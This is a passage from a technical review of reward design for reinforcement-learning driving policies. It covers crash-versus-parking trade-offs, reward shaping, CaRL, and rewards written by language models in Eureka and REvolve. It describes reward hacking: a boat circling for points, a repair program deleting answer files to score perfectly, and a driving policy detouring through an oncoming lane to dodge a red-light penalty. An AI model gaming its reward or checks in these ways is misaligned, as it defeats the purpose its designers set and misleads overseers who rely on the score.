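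The other two rewards have indifference points of one crash per 0.11 km and one per 1.02 km. The stricter one belongs to LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. It loses 1 point per second, 0.1 for each change of speed and $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$ for a collision at $v$ metres per second. A successful 40-metre trip scores −31.4, waiting until the two-minute limit scores −120, and crashing halfway scores about −2,342, so

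$$q^* = \frac{-31.4 + 120}{-31.4 + 2342} = 3.8\%$$

This is one crash per 26 trips of 40 metres each. By Knox and colleagues' estimate, a policy at this limit would crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (They print −515.71 for the crash, which must be a slip, because their final result follows from −2,342.)

The comparison in kilometres makes both rewards look worse than they are, because these trips are only 20 and 40 metres long and consist almost entirely of a junction, a bend or a crowd, where crashes are most likely. Ordinary drives also include long stretches where little can go wrong. Still, one crash in every 26 trips is far too many.

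Some results also depend on how the researchers define staying parked. In LeTS-Drive, a parked car loses 120 points because the reward penalizes elapsed time. If staying parked instead means that the owner never switches the car on, and this scores 0, then parking scores higher than even a successful trip.

Another reward includes a penalty for missing a desired speed, which Knox and colleagues hold at 60 km/h. Under that assumption, the parked car scores −3,711, compared with 175 for a crash and 550 for a successful trip. But the driver chooses its own desired speed. If it lowered that speed almost to zero, the parked car would score about 2,290. The reward would then pass the test of ranking a crash below parking, but it would also rank parking above a successful trip. Knox and colleagues expect different assumptions to leave their overall findings unchanged.

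### Does a lenient reward produce a dangerous driver?

The indifference point only marks where driving and parking earn the same reward. A trained policy has many other choices, and it may drive far more safely than its reward requires. Suppose that in the 10 km example a driver crashes on 1% of trips and could halve this by slowing down, but would lose 0.1 points per trip by doing so. A crash scores 60 points less than a success, so slowing down saves an average of $0.005 \times 60 = 0.3$ points per trip, which is more than it loses. The policy will keep driving more cautiously as long as the points saved by avoiding crashes exceed the points lost to caution.

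In Gigaflow, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is no larger than the reward for reaching four waypoints, so a driver that crashes often can still score higher than one that stays parked. The drivers nevertheless rarely crashed in self-play, where avoiding a crash seldom meant losing much progress. The lenient penalty would matter more where caution means losing a lot of progress, such as at a busy junction where the car could wait for minutes.

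A designer can therefore reasonably train on a reward that doesn't express anyone's true preferences, provided a separate measure is used to judge whether the resulting driving is acceptable. Knox and colleagues complain that researchers rarely distinguish the training reward from that measure. Most of the papers with shaped rewards judged their drivers on measures other than the reward, which makes it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from a reward that penalized them too little.

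Knox and colleagues calculated returns without discounting, although nearly all the studies used it in training. Discounting can make a learner more cautious. Suppose the 10 points for success arrive after ten seconds, a crash happens after five, and $\gamma$ is 0.99 at ten steps a second. At the start of the drive, success is worth 3.7 points and the crash −30.3. The indifference point falls from 16.7% to 10.8%, because discounting reduces the later reward more.

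Discounting has the opposite effect when the gain comes first. A driver that follows the car ahead too closely collects points for progress now and may lose points for a crash later. Discounting wouldn't have fixed the seven rewards that ranked a crash above parking either, since most of their points came from moving, before the crash penalty arrived.

Abouelazm and colleagues raise a more practical objection: people can't easily apply the checks by hand, because nobody can inspect a reward and list every loophole that a driver might find in city traffic. They suggest automating part of the job with programs that generate critical scenarios, like the ones that CAT uses in training. Comparing a crash with a parked car, however, can still be done by hand in a few lines of arithmetic.

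### When is shaping safe?

Designers add intermediate points because a reward that arrives only at the end of a drive teaches slowly. Reward shaping of this kind can speed up learning, but it can also change which policy is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, which gives a number to every situation, and adds to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$

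$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a drive of $T$ steps, the discounted additions cancel out except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a drive ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Shaping then adds this same amount to every policy's return from the starting point $s_0$, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

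For example, the potential could be minus the distance to the destination in kilometres, with no discounting. A car that starts 10 km away gains 1 point for each kilometre closer and loses 1 for each kilometre further away, so it earns nothing by circling. If it arrives, it has earned 10 points. If it crashes with 4 km to go, it has earned 6, and the formula then adds another 4 because the potential jumps from −4 to zero, so the total is again 10.

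Giving a driver 4 points when it crashes keeps the shaping neutral, absurd as it looks. A drive that crashes and one that arrives both receive 10 points in total from shaping, so they differ only in the true reward. If a designer rewards progress but leaves out these final points, progress becomes part of the goal. The designer may want that, but Knox and colleagues point out that a ride service that always drops passengers halfway then gets the same progress score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. They would prefer the service that cancels.

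A penalty for leaving the lane centre can also change which policy is best. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 points per second for each metre, and a car moves over by one metre for four seconds to pass a cyclist. It loses 0.4 points. If the extra room lowers the chance of a 60-point crash by one in a thousand, the benefit is only 0.06 points, so the best policy under this reward is to pass without moving over. With a potential of −0.1 per metre from the centre, the car would instead lose 0.1 points as it moved out and regain them as it returned, apart from a tiny effect of discounting.

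Shaping also does no lasting harm if the designer removes it early enough for the policy to adjust before training ends. Knox and colleagues' rising collision penalty works this way.

### CaRL: multiplying instead of adding

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found that a summed reward can also make training fail. For comparison, they used Roach, a 2021 planner for CARLA that learns with PPO. Roach's reward compares the car's speed, position and heading with desired values from hand-written rules, and adds up the results. This gives the policy feedback at every step, but it also rewards the policy for following the rules when they are wrong.

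The team at the University of Tübingen trained policies with two mini-batch sizes. The mini-batch size is the number of driving steps that PPO averages over for each update. Large mini-batches matter for large-scale training because they let many simulators supply data at once. The table gives the CARLA driving score, averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
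|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum of terms) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (route completion with penalties) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Roach's reward gives a stationary car in the right place full marks for position and heading, and deducts points only for speed. A policy that can't yet steer risks losing position and heading points too if it starts moving. With the larger mini-batch, the policy remained stuck at a standstill on many routes. By the end of training, it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

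Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps removes some of the randomness that helps a policy escape. Another, simpler reason may be that the policy received too few updates. They collected four times as much driving for each round of updates, so the same total amount of driving would have allowed only about a quarter as many updates, and longer training might have freed the policy.

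Their own reward for each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each $p_{i,t}$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls below 1 when the car breaks a soft rule:

- On the pavement or in lanes for oncoming traffic, the factor is 0.
- Between the lane centre and the lane marking, it falls from 1 to 0.
- It also falls from 1 to 0 as the car goes from the speed limit to 8 km/h above it.
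- If a one-second forecast predicts a collision, it is 0.5.
- Breaking all six comfort limits halves the reward, and breaking fewer costs proportionally less.

Serious faults, including collisions, leaving the road and running a red light, end the drive. $T$ is an extra loss of 1 point for colliding or running a red light, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a car completes 0.2% of its route in one step while driving 4 km/h too fast and breaking two comfort limits. It earns $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.83 = 0.083$ points instead of 0.2. A stationary car earns nothing however well it is placed, so this reward avoids the trap in Roach's. The car also can't collect points forever, because the whole route is worth only 100.

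### Does CaRL's reward pass the checks?

Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward so that a perfect drive gets the highest possible score both in training and in the CARLA test, but this doesn't guarantee that imperfect drives are ranked sensibly. A car that drives faultlessly until it crashes halfway gets $50 - 1 = 49$ points, while a parked car gets 0. CaRL's reward therefore fails Knox and colleagues' comparison, as did seven of the nine rewards they examined. This is partly deliberate, because Jaeger and colleagues keep $T$ small so that beginners don't lose points for starting to drive.

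When a learner crashes, it mainly loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the route. At CaRL's average test speed of 16.4 km/h on a 1 km training route, the discounted value of that reward is at most 4.6 points. With the extra point deducted for the crash, the total loss is at most about 5.6 points, or what the car earns in about 12 seconds of driving. The loss falls close to 1 point as the car nears its destination.

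The reward also keeps some shaping, since it penalises distance from the lane centre. Jaeger and colleagues report that without this term the policy learned to drive but ignored lanes.

### How well did CaRL drive?

CaRL scored 64 on 36 CARLA routes full of staged hazards after training on 300 million steps of driving, with a mini-batch of 16,384, for a week on eight graphics processors. A similar policy trained on 10 million steps scored 31. PlanT, an imitation planner, scored 62, and the team's reproductions of two other reinforcement learners, Roach and Think2Drive, scored 22 and 7. PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that receives advance information about each staged hazard, had the best score, 73.

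Only a small part of the 42-point lead over Roach can come directly from the reward. Better PPO settings alone raised Roach to about 34, and when each reward was used with its better mini-batch size, the difference was 4 points, which could be luck. The new reward mattered mainly because it let the team train on 30 times as much driving. They didn't try Roach's reward on 300 million steps with small mini-batches, so we don't know how well it would have done.

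CaRL needed a change for nuPlan, where a drive continues even if the car finishes its route early. A policy that could earn nothing more after finishing became aggressive and less careful to avoid collisions. The team therefore gave 60 of the 100 points for surviving until the end. A parked car now earns 60 and a car that crashes halfway earns 49.6, so the reward ranks parking above crashing halfway, which the CARLA version does not. But its indifference point is still far too high, because driving earns more than parking unless the car crashes on more than 79% of its drives.

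This version scored 90.6 on val14 with reactive traffic. The team then trained another version, using a weighted sum of progress, time to collision, speed and comfort as the reward, with the weights taken from nuPlan. They also doubled the training to a billion steps. The new version scored 93.12, the higher figure that *DriveZero* lists for CaRL. Some of the gain may come from the extra training.

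The summed reward worked here with a mini-batch of 8,192, eight times the size at which Roach's reward had failed. Jaeger and colleagues explain that nuPlan's cars start at the speed of the recorded human, so a beginner can't avoid driving, and stopping can lead to a collision with replayed traffic. In preliminary tests on CARLA, the same reward made driving worse. So whether a summed reward traps a learner depends on how its drives begin and how the traffic behaves, as well as on the reward's terms and weights.

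## How do trained drivers exploit their rewards?

A designer can find a bad exchange rate by reading a reward, but many faults appear only after a driver has trained on it. If a trained car runs a red light, for example, any of these faults could be the cause:

- A loophole: the reward penalises running red lights, but the driver has found a way through the junction that avoids the penalty. This is reward hacking.
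- A missing term: the reward doesn't cover red lights at all, so the driver stops only when this helps with something else, such as avoiding a crash.
- A mismatched test: the driver obeys the rule it learned in training, but the test defines the offence differently.

### Early exploits

Researchers who evolve programs saw rewards exploited long before anyone trained driving policies at scale. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts from the people involved. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, using their average speed over ten seconds as the fitness. The search produced tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

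In another case, a program for repairing software scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it and the other candidates perfect marks.

The example closest to driving is Robert Feldt's 1997 attempt to evolve software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. The fitness function reasonably favoured gentle stops, but the simulator had a fault. Some candidates applied a force so large that the number overflowed and was recorded as zero, so the most violent stops got perfect scores. Gigaflow's developers had the opposite problem, because gaps in their maps penalised cars for driving correctly. Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions partly because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such exploits happen.

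OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case in reinforcement learning, an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

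According to DeepMind (2020), the reward shaping wasn't potential-based, so it changed the best policy and let the boat earn points by circling. The OpenAI researchers had used the game's own score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race.

Careful design can't rule out every conflict of this kind. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards unhackable if raising the expected return under one never lowers it under the other. If policies can choose their actions at random in any proportion, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. For example, if a driver earns 1 point per kilometre, a change in policy that adds 51 km and one collision raises the score when the collision penalty is 50 points but lowers it when the penalty is 829,000. The theorem shows only that such a policy can exist, not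 that a learner will find it.

### A self-taught driver in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* contains examples of all three faults. Laur Sisask, Ardi Tampuu and Tambet Matiisen at the University of Tartu in Estonia published it in August 2026. They want to put a self-play policy in a real car in Tartu, so they adapted Gigaflow's approach to a detailed map of the city that covers 436 km of lanes.

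Each training episode takes place in a square 200 metres wide with 32 vehicles, a tenth of them parked. The simulator adds as many as 48 more stationary vehicles and some pedestrians who follow fixed paths. It switches off all traffic lights in half of the episodes. In the rest, the lights change at random intervals of 0.5 to 10 seconds.

The team trained two networks, each with about 600,000 weights, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. The Deep Sets network summarises nearby objects much as Gigaflow's does, but also has a memory. The Transformer network compares all the objects with one another and uses only information from the present moment. Each trained for eight to ten days on one graphics processor, which gave the Deep Sets network 630 years of driving experience and the slower Transformer 57 years, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

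The reward resembles Gigaflow's. In the table, $w$ is a weight drawn at random for each driver, and a step lasts 0.1 seconds.

| Term | What the driver gains or loses | Range of $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Gains 0.25 | None |
| Collision | Loses $w(1 + 0.1v)$ at $v$ m/s | 0–1 |
| Hitting the road border | Loses $w(1 + 0.1v)$ | 0–1 |
| Red light | Loses $w$ if the car's outline touches a red stop line | 0–1 |
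| Comfort | Loses $w$ per step above 3 m/s² | 0–0.01 |
| Lane direction | Loses about $w$ per step when facing against the lane | 0.000025–0.025 |
| Lane centring | Loses about $w$ per step for each metre from a preferred line | 0.000025–0.0025 |
| Speed | Gains up to 0.00025 per step above 2.5 m/s | None |

For the tests, the team set every weight to its maximum. These are the driving scores on the three CARLA suites:

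| Routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official testing routes | 30 ± 1 | 29 ± 2 | 93 ± 1 |
| LAV | 27 ± 3 | 17 ± 2 | 99 ± 1 |
| Longest6 | 18 ± 1 | 23 ± 0.3 | 92 ± 2 |

The Transformer avoids crashes better than its scores suggest. It hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did, with 15 collisions across all three suites, and completed 67–84% of its routes. But it often took wrong turns and broke many traffic rules. CARLA multiplies penalties together, so a car that runs four red lights can score at most 24. On Waymax, which doesn't count red lights, the Transformer scored 96.35 to Gigaflow's 99.16, although it collided in 2.20% of scenes compared with Gigaflow's 0.43%.

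### Two causes of red-light violations

The team watched recordings of 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. Training penalises a car only for touching the line while the light is red, but CARLA also records a violation if the light turns red before the car is fully inside the junction. A car that crosses the line on yellow can therefore avoid the training penalty but still commit a violation in CARLA.

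The other 16%, or about 18 violations, were reward hacking. The simulated stop line covers only the lane that leads into the junction. The car moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty.

The published weights give an idea of when this detour pays, although the paper doesn't include the calculation. At the test weights, crossing the red line costs 1 point. Driving against the lane costs about 0.025 points per step, or 0.25 per second. For a detour that lasts $d$ seconds, the detour is cheaper than crossing the line if

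$$0.25\,d < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad d < 4 \text{ seconds}$$

At 5 m/s, a car covers 20 metres in that time, which should be enough to pass the end of a stop line.

This assumes that the car doesn't crash or brake hard, and that the simulator compares the car's direction with the oncoming lane once the car is in it. If the simulator kept using the car's own lane, the driver would lose points only for being off centre. For a lane 3.5 metres away, the driver would lose about 0.009 points per step, and the limit would rise to about 11 seconds.

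The driver can also wait for green, which isn't penalized but delays the next waypoints. The simulator places waypoints about five seconds apart, so a moving car earns about 0.05 points per second from them. If driving continues indefinitely and there is no discounting, a two-second detour loses as many points as ten seconds of waiting. No training light stays red for more than ten seconds, so at the test weights the detour scores better than waiting only if it is very short.

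One possible reason the car took the detour in the tests is that most drivers in training lost much less reward for it. Half of them had lane-direction weights below 0.0025, so they lost less than 0.05 points for two seconds in the oncoming lane, about as much as for one second of waiting. All the drivers share one network, so a habit that raised the reward at low weights may have carried over to high ones. The team could check this by counting detours at different weights.

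### Rules missing from the reward

The reward has no term for stop signs. Tartu's map uses the same kind of line for stop and yield signs, and yield signs are much more common there, so the team did not want the car to stop at every line. CARLA does penalise cars that fail to stop. The team reviewed 117 of these violations:

- In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to give way to.
- In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
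- In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Most of these violations would have been legal at a yield sign, but the 14% would not.

To test whether the policy used the stop lines at all, the team set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, contrary to the traffic rules. If a coin toss had decided each scene, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene.

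The same policy drove both cars, so they could avoid each other without following the human rule. In the CARLA tests, two of the Transformer's collisions happened because it didn't yield at a four-way stop.

The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. In 64 scenes with someone waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped in 39%. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it yielded in 85% of scenes, either by passing behind the person (71%) or by stopping (14%), and drove across in front of them in the other 15%. The car may collide with someone who is crossing, but a person waiting on the pavement doesn't affect the reward. The policy's input also doesn't label which objects are people, so it has to infer this from their size and speed.

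But the policy learned some customs that were not part of its reward. In 128 scenes, the car started in the wrong lane for its next turn, and it turned from the wrong lane only once. Changing lanes first probably helped it reach its waypoints and avoid collisions, so the existing reward terms were enough to teach this, but they did not teach the car to give way at stop lines.

### Would more training or more terms help?

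The Tartu team suggests training larger networks for longer and adding the missing rules to the reward. One new term would penalise passing a pedestrian who is waiting to cross, and another would penalise driving through a junction while the light is red. The second would also penalise the detour and bring training closer to CARLA's definition, but it would need an exception for cars that enter on green and get stuck behind a queue.

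Other rules are harder to write down. The team has not found a general way to calculate whether a car yielded at a stop line, and suggests learning such behaviour from human driving, as Cornelisse and colleagues did.

More training should help with plain mistakes, such as turning too sharply and hitting the kerb. It seems less likely to help when a detour earns more reward, since a better learner should find the detour more reliably. Gigaflow doesn't seem to fit this argument, because it trained for far longer than the Transformer but had a red-light infraction rate of 0.00–0.04 on the three CARLA suites, compared with the Transformer's 2.20–3.66. As far as the Tartu team knows, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues modelled red lights and their penalty in a very similar way, and the team can't explain the difference. Gigaflow also had a larger network and trained on versions of CARLA's own maps,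 but nobody has tested whether the longer training or either of these matters.

*CounterPlay* (2026) continued training a different self-play policy, which still struggled to yield and to reach its goals in time after 100 billion steps. Another billion steps of ordinary PPO changed its score on a set of interactive scenes by less than half a point. The paper's method returns to a moment before a failure, looks for a driving style that would have worked better and trains the policy on it. This scored 7.9 points higher than continued PPO. But the extra billion steps added only 1% to the training, so the result doesn't show what ten times as much would do.

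### Training on the benchmark score

A developer can make the reward match the test by using the test score as the reward. Any loophole in the test is then also a loophole in the reward, and the score is no longer an independent check. Entrants in the CARLA contest exploited its score by stopping partway along the route. Training on a score can produce similar exploits without anyone intending them.

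Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, studied this with NAVSIM, a benchmark in which a model plans the next four seconds of driving from a recorded moment. A controller then steers a simulated car along the plan while the other road users replay the recording. The score is

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

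where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. The benchmark also measures whether the car drives in the right direction, but gives this no weight.

The researchers compared released models before and after reinforcement learning. Heading jitter measures how unevenly the planned path changes direction, in radians.

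| Model | Score | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

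The first two models came out in 2025 and the others in 2026. ReCogDrive and NoRD were trained on the NAVSIM score itself, and Qwen-Drive on a modified version with an extra reward for staying close to the recorded path. The DiffusionDrive row compares two released versions, so other changes may have contributed to the difference.

The first three models scored higher, but their lane keeping got worse and their plans became less smooth. Qwen-Drive's small loss in direction is within the statistical error. NoRD improved on every measure in the table. Zhu and colleagues point out that it started from a lower score and had more room to improve. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept it from producing strange paths.

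They also found that the score barely responds to some faults. In 42 pairs of otherwise nearly equal plans, one plan in each pair drove an average of 8.8 metres in the wrong direction, yet the average difference in score was 0.00002. The comfort limits are so lenient that only 0.14% of the plans they evaluated failed them. Smoothing DiffusionDrive's plans removed at least 70% of the jitter but changed the average score by less than 0.01.

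Rough plans may be harmless if the controller smooths them out before passengers feel them. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-2B's average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² in its plans, but only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² in the simulated car. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a closed-loop test on 288 difficult scenes, in which the models made a new plan every half second. In one version a controller followed each plan, and in the other the simulator moved the car exactly as planned.

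| Model | Score with a controller | Score with exact playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

Reinforcement learning made the first two models much worse with exact playback. Qwen-Drive left the road in 111 scenes, up from 26, whereas with a controller the number fell from 66 to 27. In an earlier playback test, 83% of its plans after reinforcement learning included slowing down. But half a second later, the next plan usually set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for that moment. In 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan did this.

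The reversal shows that these models' gains from reinforcement learning depend on how the car carries out the plan, so a developer would have to test them again with the actual car's controller. It doesn't show that the models would drive worse on the road after this training. Exact playback is less realistic than a controller, because no real car follows a plan perfectly.

NAVSIM's score is still useful for comparing models. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight methods on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. The correlation between the two scores was 0.90, although with only eight methods the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. Some methods also changed places in the ranking. The older measure, distance from the human's path, had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving. But a correlation across different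 methods doesn't show that training a model on NAVSIM's score will make it drive better.

Some developers change the score before they train on it. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a Waymo benchmark that compares a plan with up to three paths rated by people. The official score checks the plan only at three and five seconds, so the car could swerve in between without losing points. It also counts only the best match, so a model could learn to copy whichever rated path is easiest. For training, the researchers check the plan at every second from one to five and combine all the rated paths, giving more weight to higher-rated paths. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the model can't change them by moving closer to one path. The researchers still report results with the official score.

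## What can replace a hand-written reward?

People can often recognise good driving even when they can't express it as a formula. Some researchers therefore let people choose between reward functions written by a language model, or infer a reward from people's driving and ratings. Other researchers write the goals by hand, but rank them or score each one separately instead of adding them up.

### Evolving the reward program

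A reward function is a short computer program, so a language model can write one. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and parts of the simulator's code, and asked for 16 reward programs. It trained a policy with each one and scored the results with the task's own fitness function. GPT-4 then received the best program, its score and a record of how each reward term had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. After five rounds, the rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

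This automates the trial-and-error design that Knox and colleagues warned about, so the rewards may still suit only one learning algorithm. It also requires a fitness function, which is easy to write for opening a door but not for driving. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone who could write a good fitness function for driving could probably write a good reward too.

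Hazra and colleagues therefore used human judges. They worked in AirSim, a simulator with realistic images, where the car had to drive for 1,000 steps through a neighbourhood with parked cars, moving cars and animals. The policy received camera images and a few readings such as speed, and chose one of 33 steering angles with the throttle on or off. The search worked like this:

1. Give GPT-4 the task and a list of available variables, and ask for 16 reward programs.
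2. Train one policy with each program for 500,000 steps.
3. Show ten people pairs of 30- to 40-second videos of the trained drivers. Each person judges 20 pairs and ticks boxes for what was good and what needs work.
4. Turn the choices into ratings. Keep a new program if its rating is at least the average of its sub-population.
5. Choose parents, favouring high ratings. Half the time, GPT-4 changes one term of a single parent, and otherwise it combines the best terms of two. Return to step 2.

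The ratings use the Elo system from chess. Every driver starts at 1500, and the expected result for driver A against driver B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the rating. After each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie) and $E_A$. A driver rated 1600 should beat one rated 1400 about 76% of the time, so it gains only 8 points for winning but loses 24 for losing.

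GPT-4 uses the ticked boxes to decide what to change. In one example, the raters liked everything except the steering. Apart from an adjustable factor, the program's steering term was $e^{-s/0.1}$, where $s$ measures how much the last few steering commands varied. GPT-4 squared $s/0.1$, which raised the reward for a small variation of 0.05 from 0.61 to 0.78 and cut it for a large one of 0.2 from 0.14 to 0.02.

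After the search had run for seven generations, a new group of people compared the best drivers from each method. Hazra and colleagues also used some of the rewards to train new policies in two other AirSim environments.

| Driver | Elo rating | Steps driven in a new landscape, out of 1,500 | Steps driven in heavier traffic, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1586 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1,146 ± 297 | 135 ± 31 |
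| REvolve with a written fitness function | 1529 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 759 ± 167 | 99 ± 28 |
| Eureka with a written fitness function | 1411 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 710 ± 199 | 71 ± 22 |

REvolve clearly beat the expert's reward, whose weights the team had tuned by a grid search. By the Elo formula, people would prefer REvolve's driver about 74% of the time. Its near-tie with the human driver is less meaningful, because a single different verdict could have reversed the 11-point gap. One comparison between equally rated drivers moves each rating by 16 points. In heavier traffic, the human finished the drive, but REvolve's driver lasted about a seventh of it. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the policy's vision sometimes missed oncoming cars, which no reward can fix directly.

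Human feedback also added less than the search itself. On the scale of the written fitness function, the expert's reward reached 0.65, the version with that function reached 0.81, and the version with human feedback reached 0.84. These results come from only two runs. People had already chosen most of the reward's terms, because the instructions to GPT-4 specified a speed of 9 to 10.5 m/s, smooth driving and a position near the centre of the road.

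### What the judges could not see

One advantage of REvolve is that anyone can read the finished reward. Its best program gives −100 for a collision and −10 for driving below 4.5 m/s, but then limits the total to between −1 and 1, so the car loses 1 point per step for either fault. A crash ends the drive, so the car loses that point only once, whereas a stopped car keeps losing points.

Suppose a blocked road forces the car to wait for $n$ steps, after which it earns the maximum of 1 point per step for the rest of a long drive. With REvolve's discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth

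$$-\frac{1 - 0.99^n}{0.01} + \frac{0.99^n}{0.01} = 200 \times 0.99^n - 100$$

Crashing at once is worth −1, which is more than waiting 70 steps or longer is worth. A crash is also worth more than staying parked under this reward, the same fault that Knox and colleagues found in hand-written rewards.

The speed term seems to be backwards too. As printed, it gives 0.24 points at the ideal speed and 1.76 points outside the target range. This may be a mistake in the published code, and the limit on the total would hide part of its effect.

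The raters judged videos, so they could notice either fault only if it changed the driving they saw. They also saw very little of each driver. Ten people judging 20 pairs each watch 400 clips per generation, or at most about 25 for each new driver. If a driver crashed once an hour, there would be only about a one in four chance that at least one of its clips showed a crash. The raters' choices determine what this method selects for, and they can specify style much better than safety.

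Longer videos would help, but the search already takes a lot of computing. Seven generations require 112 trained policies, and each generation took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors. If every policy needed a training run like Gigaflow's, at just under $8,000 each, one search would cost almost $900,000.

### Letting a model judge

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, replaced most of the human judging with a second AI model. They asked for a driver that would win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship, which Sony's developers had found hard to write down for Sophy. GPT-4o wrote ten rewards per round, and the team trained drivers on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of drivers, using video and recorded data. One researcher watched only the winner and wrote comments for the next round.

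After four rounds, the team trained final drivers and raced them against 19 of the game's built-in cars. A driver counted as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the course than the worst of five Sophy drivers.

| Method | Valid drivers | Better than Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
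| Several rewards per round, with a model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 74% of pairs of drivers, and people agreed with each other on 79%. Yet without a person's comments, most of the final drivers broke the limits. The model was therefore nearly as good as a person at choosing between drivers, but not at explaining what the winner should do differently.

A system that selects its own rewards from a poor initial set could also drift from what its designers intended. *DriveMind* (2025) warns that the automatic version of REvolve could reinforce unintended biases if nobody constrains the feedback loop.

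In *EvoNav* (2026), a language model evolves rewards for robots that move among people, testing them in three stages. *R^2E* (2026) criticises earlier methods, including Eureka, for using the language model as a random sampler with no assigned role. Newer language models still need trial and error. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), GPT-5.2 revised the reward of a CARLA controller that steers through curves. The first revision improved some steering measures but made the car cover less of its route, so the reward needed more changes.

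### Inferring a reward from drives

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from recorded driving, choosing one under which the recorded drives would score better than the alternatives, and then trains a policy on it. Unlike a copy of the driver's actions, an inferred reward could in principle also apply on roads the driver never saw. Cornelisse and colleagues use human data without inferring a reward.

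The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same drive. Suppose a driver slows from 50 to 30 km/h outside a school, where there are children, a 30 km/h limit that applies all day and a speed camera. These three rewards explain this equally well but lead to different driving elsewhere:

| The driver loses points for | At the school | Same road at midnight, camera on | School hours, camera removed |
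|---|---|---|---|
| Endangering children | 30 km/h | 50 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Breaking the speed limit | 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Getting a fine | 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |

Recordings from all three situations could help tell these explanations apart, but they would still reveal little about the size of the penalty. If slowing down takes five extra seconds and the driver loses 1 point per second, the drive shows only that the driver valued slowing down at more than 5 points, which could be 6 or 6 million. Even a reward of zero for everything is consistent with the drive, since every speed would then be equally good.

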